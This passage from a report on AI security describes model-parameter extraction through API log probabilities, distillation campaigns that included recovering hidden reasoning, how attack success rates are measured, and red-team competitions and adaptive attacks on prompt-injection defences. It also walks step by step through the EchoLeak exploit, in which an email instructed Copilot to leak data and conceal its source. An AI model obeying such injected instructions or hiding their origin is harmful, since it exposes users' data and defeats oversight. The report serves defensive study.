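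The attacker can also use the same lists to recover W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy case, the first two lists written side by side form a matrix equal to W × G, where G contains the two secret hidden vectors. The attacker can't separate W from G, because a model with final layer W × G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ × g, in place of W and g, would produce exactly the same scores.

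### What the researchers took from OpenAI

Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's programming interface (API) showed log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token the model had originally ranked first. They then compared the five log probabilities and subtracted the bias to get four scores per query. For a model with a width of 1,024, the attack requires at least 1,024 lists of 1,024 scores, or about 260,000 queries at four scores per query.

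With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers recovered the final layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, apart from the unknown matrix. According to the notes to the paper's results, they did not attempt this on the other three models, to protect the weights, although one sentence in the paper implies that they recovered the final layers of all five.

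Carlini and colleagues did not recover any other layer. They saw no obvious way to extend the method, because the steps before the last one are not simple multiplications. One layer is only a small part of a working model, and they saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it. But the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. One simple measure is to refuse requests that use both the bias and the log probabilities, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much. Removing the bias option would be safer, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to certain words. Another team found the same vulnerability at about the same time, so a malicious group could probably have found it too.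 Parameter extraction from language models is at the second grade of evidence, meaning that researchers have demonstrated it on deployed systems.

### Copying behaviour instead

Distillation requires no algebra. The model trained on the saved answers, called the "student", can differ from the original in width, design and parameters.

Small projects of this kind are common and often public. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One is a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

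The campaigns that American companies have reported are much larger. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The traffic came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that are banned.

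OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a US House committee. According to The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning in languages other than English. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google attributed the extraction attempts it blocked in 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, so the practice is not confined to China.

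Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher figures. The table also includes totals for Zhipu and Xiaomi from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and divides each total by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
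| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also depend on how much traffic Anthropic can link to each company. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. That is about 640,000 a day. If both figures are right, the average for the rest of June and July must have been at least 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily use or Anthropic later identified traffic it had missed.

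### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Much of this effort went into obtaining the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning shows a student model the steps it would otherwise have to infer from final answers. Suppliers therefore tend to hide the raw reasoning or replace it with a summary.

Some of the methods were simple. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Another company tried more than 12,000 techniques, each in a separate request, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

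Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the raw reasoning. A customer's program could send the reference back later so that Claude could continue from where it had stopped. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a fault in the API's design by saving these references, opening new conversations and getting Claude to turn the references back into readable text.

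Anthropic has since changed the API to detect when someone has altered earlier parts of a conversation. Some developers who made such changes for ordinary reasons had to rewrite their software. A temporary workaround spares them this work, but Anthropic warns on its support site that it can greatly increase the amount of text Claude produces. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported early results in October suggesting that its safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. That estimate covers only the distillation Anthropic can recognise.

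The recovery of hidden reasoning fits the usual idea of a security incident better than the rest of the copying, because somebody exploited a vulnerability to get information the supplier had kept confidential. But the supplier sells ordinary answers to anyone who pays. Google wrote that extraction and distillation don't typically put average users at risk, since they do not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. It presents them as a risk mainly to the developer. On that view, a company could lose the advantage of years of research without having had a security incident, and an incident database would have to decide whether to include the case.

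### The US advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the companies' complaint in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also say distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy.

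The advisory contains at least one mistake about dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or combined several campaigns. Still, the mistake is a reason to trust the advisory a little less, because readers can't see the underlying evidence and have to rely on the agencies to be careful.

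The agencies' advice includes subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. This amounts to data poisoning. Honest customers whose use looked suspicious would also receive altered answers, and would be unlikely to notice.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation "groundless and legally unsound", in EconoTimes' translation. A US official told Reuters that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The state newspaper Global Times published the same reply in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quotes a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime describing the allegations as an attempt to "kick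 away the ladder".

The reply that distillation is a standard technique doesn't address the fake accounts or the recovery of hidden reasoning. The American companies agree that the technique is standard, and developers regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that American developers now build products on Chinese open models, but this does little to support the reply, because companies publish open models so that others can build on them.

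### How good the evidence is

The suppliers hold the logs and no outsider can check them, but the logs are well suited to showing volume and coordination. In February, Anthropic described accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many unconnected customers would be unlikely to behave like this.

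Linking the traffic to a particular company is harder. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence if others could examine it. But shared resellers make mistakes more likely. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

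It is even harder to establish what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic states that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but traffic logs would not normally show this because the training took place on Alibaba's computers. The logs might contain evidence of it in this case, because Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build their internal systems and could have revealed their plans in the process.

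Some of the counted exchanges may never have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude almost 300,000 times in ten days, passed off the replies as coming from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Any exchanges it did not save were deceptive resale of Claude rather than distillation.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to complain, since the companies they accuse sell cheaper competing models. In its February announcement, Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a connection that a commentary published by Fudan University (2026) notes too. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore gain from counting broadly and have little reason to publish evidence that might weaken their case, though this doesn't make the logs false. The US agencies may not provide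 independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

#### Who decides what counts as wrong

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. That authorisation depends on the supplier's terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission to do so. The same million queries could therefore breach one customer's contract and be normal use for another, and a supplier could change what counts as an attack by changing its terms.

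Reuters notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. But Anthropic also accuses the resellers of using stolen credit cards and API keys, which would harm the owners of those cards and keys regardless of the terms of service or anyone's view of distillation. If reports recorded the means of access separately from its purpose, readers who disagree about distillation could still agree about the fraud.

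#### What the copier gains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, including advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

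The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copier's model improved. The Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 selected answers were worth training on, and millions of repetitive ones might add little. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled data and one without, and compare the results. Only the copier can run this test on its own models, and it has no reason to publish the result. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns could plausibly have helped a great deal, but that doesn't establish how much Qwen or Kimi improved. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

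Large-scale distillation without permission therefore reaches the third grade of evidence, which means that real actors have used it against deployed systems. The evidence comes mostly from the accusers' own records, though several suppliers describe similar conduct. Distillation doesn't reach the fourth grade for the suppliers, because nobody has shown how much revenue or advantage any of them lost.

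The best-described damage was to customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the two companies forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, which exposed names, email addresses, internal documents and working passwords. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) put this leak of Chinese users' data in its headline. If Anthropic's account is accurate, those customers lost confidentiality, but this was not an attack on the AI system they were using, because the companies they trusted gave the data away.

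### Queries and stolen files

"Stealing a model" can also mean copying the file that holds its parameters. A thief with the file can run the exact model immediately, without the supplier's accounts, limits or monitoring, and can compute exact gradients, which makes other attacks easier. A distiller has to pay for queries and training, and ends up with a different model that resembles the original mainly on the kinds of task the queries covered.

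| | Parameter extraction | Distillation | File theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | Queries | Queries, sometimes through fake accounts | A break-in, or an insider |
| What the attacker gets | One layer, up to an unknown matrix | A student with similar behaviour | All the parameters |
| What helps prevent it | Limits on score information | Account checks, usage monitoring, hidden reasoning | Ordinary protection of servers and staff access |

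The campaigns described by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US agencies relied on queries, so they are not evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A supplier could stop all distillation and still lose its weights through a faulty router, a weakness that AI security shares with ordinary computer security. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation either, because anyone who can use the model can save its answers.

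## Benchmarks and attack competitions: what a success rate measures

The evidence on distillation comes mostly from suppliers' private logs. Benchmarks and attack competitions give firmer numbers, because the organisers choose the targets and record every attempt. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of the attempts worked. A success rate from such a test estimates how often an attack works once somebody tries it. Estimating how often criminals try, and how much a successful attack harms the victim, requires evidence from real incidents.

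### How testers arrive at a rate

Testers start with a threat model and then write scenarios. In a typical scenario, an agent summarises an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The attacks may come from a fixed list of known attacks, a program that devises new ones, or a person. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack succeeded.

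Each of these choices can change the rate without any change in the system under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. They discuss a published comparison in which two jailbreaking methods scored 89% and 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The 31% came from generating one answer to each harmful request. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. So the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

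Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, yet answering them still raises a model's attack success rate.

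Judges also make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed (α = 50%). The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it counts 76% of successful attacks (T) and 16% of failed ones (F) as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, T is 90% and F is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

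When real successes are rare, false positives can make up most of the recorded successes. If the true success rate (α) is 0.1%, and scoring detects 90% of real successes (T = 0.9) but also counts 1% of failures as successes (F = 1%), the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten recorded successes are false. Testers can avoid much of this error by using scenarios where software can check the outcome, such as whether the agent sent an email.

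### A public competition against AI agents

The security company Gray Swan held the 2025 competition over about a month, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants attacked 22 language models, whose names the organisers hid, across 44 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent simulated tools and a policy to follow. In one, a shopping agent's instructions stated that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. Software judged the attempts first, and experts from UK and US government institutes handled appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800.

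Participants succeeded repeatedly against every model. Indirect prompt injection had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for arguing with the agent in the chat.

This competition's results give at least three overall success rates, so a supplier could accurately quote a low figure and a critic a high one. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The organisers' average is 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could evidently include several attempts. Participants eventually induced every target behaviour, so the rate by behaviour was 100%.

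The models were commercial products or soon would be, but the organisers had built the agents around them and simulated their tools. The results are therefore slightly weaker than the second grade of evidence, an attack shown on a deployed system. The number of attempts also reflects the prizes and doesn't measure how often criminals try such attacks.

Gray Swan then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their policies on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models did so on nearly 100%. High rates were expected for models in the competition, because the organisers had selected attacks that worked. The failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part, are more informative.

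Within a year, the attack success rate was almost zero for one model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.1% for a single attempt on 19 ART scenarios, and the rate was still near zero at 100 attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a single-attempt rate of about 18%. Some of this difference must be real improvement. But if the attacks dated from 2025, they may also have become less effective with age, and a fixed list of attacks doesn't show how the model would do against someone targeting it specifically.

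### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from programs that used gradients, trial-and-error learning or evolutionary search, and from more than 500 people in an online contest. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

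Several of the defences had low attack success rates on AgentDojo, an automated benchmark for prompt injection. In the benchmark, an agent carries out office tasks with simulated tools such as a chat service and a calendar, and some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues replaced the benchmark's fixed set of attacks with their own search program.

| Defence | How it works | AgentDojo's fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
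|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 2% | 96% |

The low scores had mainly shown that the defences stopped attacks their developers already knew about. Separate detectors that screen text for injections did little better. The most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71% of injections. Google's Model Armor, a commercial detector, failed more than 90% of the time, though the evidence for that figure is second-grade.

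Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker, but often wasn't necessary. MELON is a defence that runs each task a second time without the user's request and compares the agent's actions across the two runs. It failed 76% of the time against an attack program that had no information about it, and 95% of the time when the program had full details of how it worked.

These rates are not estimates of how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked detectors, their program also received the detector's confidence score after each try. The phishers in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues had no comparable feedback. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most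 of the known attacks on deployed systems.

People still found attacks that the programs missed. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69% and the human contestants in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any one of several hundred contestants succeeded.

Although a successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, a failed one shows only that particular testers did not break it with the budget they had. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the testers tried hard, and readers can't interpret it without knowing how much effort they made.

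### One attempt and many

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

Attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, but repeated attempts can never succeed in more than 5% of scenarios.

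| Attempts per scenario | Breached if every scenario has a 0.5% rate | Breached if 5% of scenarios have a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5.0% |

The two cases also call for different remedies. If every scenario is slightly vulnerable, the operator should limit attack attempts and watch for repeated ones. If a few scenarios account for all the successes, the operator can fix those or keep the agent away from them.

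Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is detailed enough to show which case is closer to the truth. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The third column below gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt would have succeeded if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

| Model, with reasoning switched on | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
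|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |

In every row, attackers breached fewer scenarios than would be expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker ones. The detectors, which inspect material before the model acts on it, cut Fable 5.1's successful attempts by 78% but the number of breached scenarios by only 42%. They would therefore greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker with one try, but only moderately reduce it for an attacker with 200.

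Forty scenarios is also a small sample. If they were a random sample of coding tasks, 31 breaches out of 40 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89%, and more attempts on the same scenarios would hardly narrow it.

#### When nothing gets through

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, 300 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the usual 95% upper bound after 300 failed attacks is 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a success. An agent that reads 10,000 malicious emails a year could pass the 300-trial test and still be compromised by as many as 100 of them.

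Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a test of fixed size with no failures tells a tester less about the failure rate when failures are rarer. If a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

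The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% if the attempts were independent. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure had risen to 78.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

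### Comparing suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI both published prompt-injection results in the second half of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, generated the attacks. For the later GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites successful-defence rates of 99.99% and 97.13% from an update that OpenAI published on 7 October. The corresponding attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%.

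| Model | Indirect prompt-injection test | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade in coding scenarios, share of attempts | 9.26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests, share of attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% |

These figures don't support a comparison between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, because the attackers and scenarios differ. Depending on which figures were chosen, attacks would appear to succeed against Fable 5.1 about a thirtieth as often as against GPT-6 Sol, or more than three times as often.

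Two of Anthropic's models rank in opposite order on the two tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which has 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios, Fable 5.1 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 (1.0% against 4.8% at 15 attempts), but it did much worse than Opus 5 against Shade. This is probably because the benchmark replays known attacks, while Gray Swan trained Shade on the scenarios used in the Shade test. The benchmark also covers computer use and other tools as well as coding, but that can't explain the reversal, since Fable 5.1's rate on the coding part was only 0.3% at 15 attempts.

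Anthropic describes the Shade test as generous to the attacker, because real attackers know the system less well and risk detection each time they try. But the test also favoured the model in one respect, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

The fairest comparison comes from running one benchmark on several suppliers' models, as Gray Swan did. At 15 attempts, the strongest model from another supplier, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Differences this large probably reflect a real advantage for Claude on these attacks. The conditions still weren't identical:

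- Gray Swan tested Claude without its special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other models ran as their suppliers offer them to the public, with or without extra safeguards.
- Competitors in Gray Swan's contests tailor their attacks to the models they face, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic left such models out of its comparison for this reason.
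- Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 skipped the scenarios on graphical computer use, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1.
- A filter for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of the coding ones, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score therefore belongs partly to Opus 4.8.

Rates this low also depend on very few events. Anthropic counted five successful attacks, one of them against Opus 4.8, in 7,124 runs, a rate of about 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

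A single setting can spoil a comparison unnoticed. In earlier system cards, some results for Claude 5 models "without thinking" came from runs in which the models had reasoned before answering, because a default in Anthropic's API had changed. Gray Swan later found and corrected the mistake. Readers of a competitor's results usually cannot check for such mistakes.

A supplier can more reasonably compare successive versions of its own model if it keeps the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts the same. The fall from 3.77% to 2.87% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol may show progress, but only if OpenAI used the same test both times.

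### From a success rate to a risk

The expected loss from attacks in a year is roughly

loss = N × s × H

where N is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed and H is the average harm per success. Suppose that a public chatbot gives way to 0.1% of attacks and an agent that approves invoices gives way to 5%. Attackers make a million attempts on the chatbot, and each success costs $100, for a total of $100,000. They make 40 attempts on the invoice agent, and each success costs $20,000, for a total of $40,000. The chatbot has one fiftieth of the success rate and more than twice the loss.

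Benchmarks and competitions estimate s. Evidence on N and H has to come from real incidents, and existing incident databases don't provide rates. The three quantities also affect one another. N may fall if attackers give up on a system after repeated failures, or rise if they concentrate on it because a success is worth a lot. The value of s in real use may also differ from the test result, because criminals and contestants have different skills and budgets.

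An average success rate does not show whether attacks succeed separately or all at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If the thousand attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would mean about one victim per mailing. If each email works on either all the agents or none, the same rate means that about one mailing in a thousand compromises every agent and the rest fail. The expected number of victims is the same, but the second pattern is much harder to insure against or recover from.

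Defenders of benchmarks reply that incident data arrive too late, since somebody has to be harmed before there is anything to record. Nasr and colleagues justify publishing their attacks by arguing that, without good public tests, companies would deploy defences that only appear to work, and real attackers would be the ones to discover the flaws. The 2025 competition tested whether agents would take forbidden actions through their tools, and the attackers who took over Instagram accounts exploited this kind of failure in Meta's support assistant. A company that had tested its assistant in the same way would have had a chance to remove the permission before attackers exploited it.

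Kaur adds that people who dismiss benchmarks as nearly worthless go too far. For common failures, a few hundred prompts are enough to learn something useful, though a skilled attacker can learn more from fewer. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure with a rate of one in a thousand. But a campaign that breaks 90% of safe and unsafe systems alike provides no evidence about whether a system is safe. Attacks that defeat almost every defence show that the defences are inadequate, but do little to help a buyer choose between them.

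The reply is a convincing case for testing. A benchmark can reveal a fault while it is still cheap to repair, and no incident database can do that for an attack nobody has yet used. But a company with limited money still needs incident data to decide which faults to repair first, because that decision depends on N and H. Tests of a model with simulated tools can also miss faults in how a particular product connects the model to its users' data, such as EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without the user clicking on anything.

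## EchoLeak: one AI vulnerability from discovery to public record

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. An outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential data that the employee's Copilot had looked up. The start-up Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it, published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, and said no customer had been affected. Coordinated disclosure worked much as intended, but the public record contains little that would help another supplier find the same fault in its own assistant.

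### How an email could get data out

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, then adding what it finds to the model's prompt. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can send an employee an email, and the search may return that email together with internal documents. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim's researchers turned this into an attack:

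1. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to spot prompt injection. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI.
2. Copilot's search had to pick out the email. The researchers made it long and divided it into sections, each presented as a guide to a different subject, such as leave of absence, with the same instructions in every section.
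3. When the employee asked about one of these subjects, the model read the instructions. They told it to take the most sensitive information it could see and put it into the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically.
5. The browser would load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. One approved Teams service fetched any address that it received, so it passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

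The email also told its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not show where the instructions had come from.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, assumes in its threat model that the employee occasionally uses the assistant.

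Only the first three steps depend on how a language model or its search works, and the last two are fairly conventional web faults. Fixing only the Teams service would have stopped this version, but the researchers also had a version that used an ordinary link, which the employee had to click, and another that went through SharePoint and required the employee to accept an invitation.

### Report, repair and publication

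Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Most of the later dates in the table come from GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, and the change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim reports the vulnerability to Microsoft |
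| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves the CVE identifier |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first repair |
| May 2025 | Microsoft finds related problems and installs a fuller repair on its servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record and Aim publishes its research |
| 10 July 2025 | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own score |
| 4 August 2025 | The record gains a link to Aim's research |

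Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the repair had taken five months, which was very long for a fault like this, partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral date the repair to May, which would mean it took about four months.

Microsoft's statement that no customer was affected is plausible, because stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service and might have left traces there. But in the statement Goldman quotes, Microsoft doesn't explain how it checked, and outsiders can't verify the claim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 June 2025, three days after publication, but it would not necessarily have known of a theft that the victim had not noticed.

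EchoLeak is therefore second-grade evidence, an attack shown on a deployed system. The only people identified as having carried it out are Aim's researchers, although Reddy and Gujral make it sound like an incident when they write that somebody had "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system.

### Two severity scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the NVD gave it 7.5 (high). Both used the same version of CVSS, but they disagreed on two of the eight components.

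| Component | Microsoft | NVD | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of attack | Network | Network | Well: the email comes from outside |
| Complexity | Low | Low | Poorly: success depends on the search and the model |
| Privileges required | None | None | Well: the attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | None | Partly: the employee must ask a question |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Poorly: it is unclear where Copilot ends |
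| Confidentiality | High | High | Well: the attack can expose anything in the model's prompt |
| Integrity | Low | None | Partly: the attacker alters an answer but no files |
| Availability | None | None | Well |

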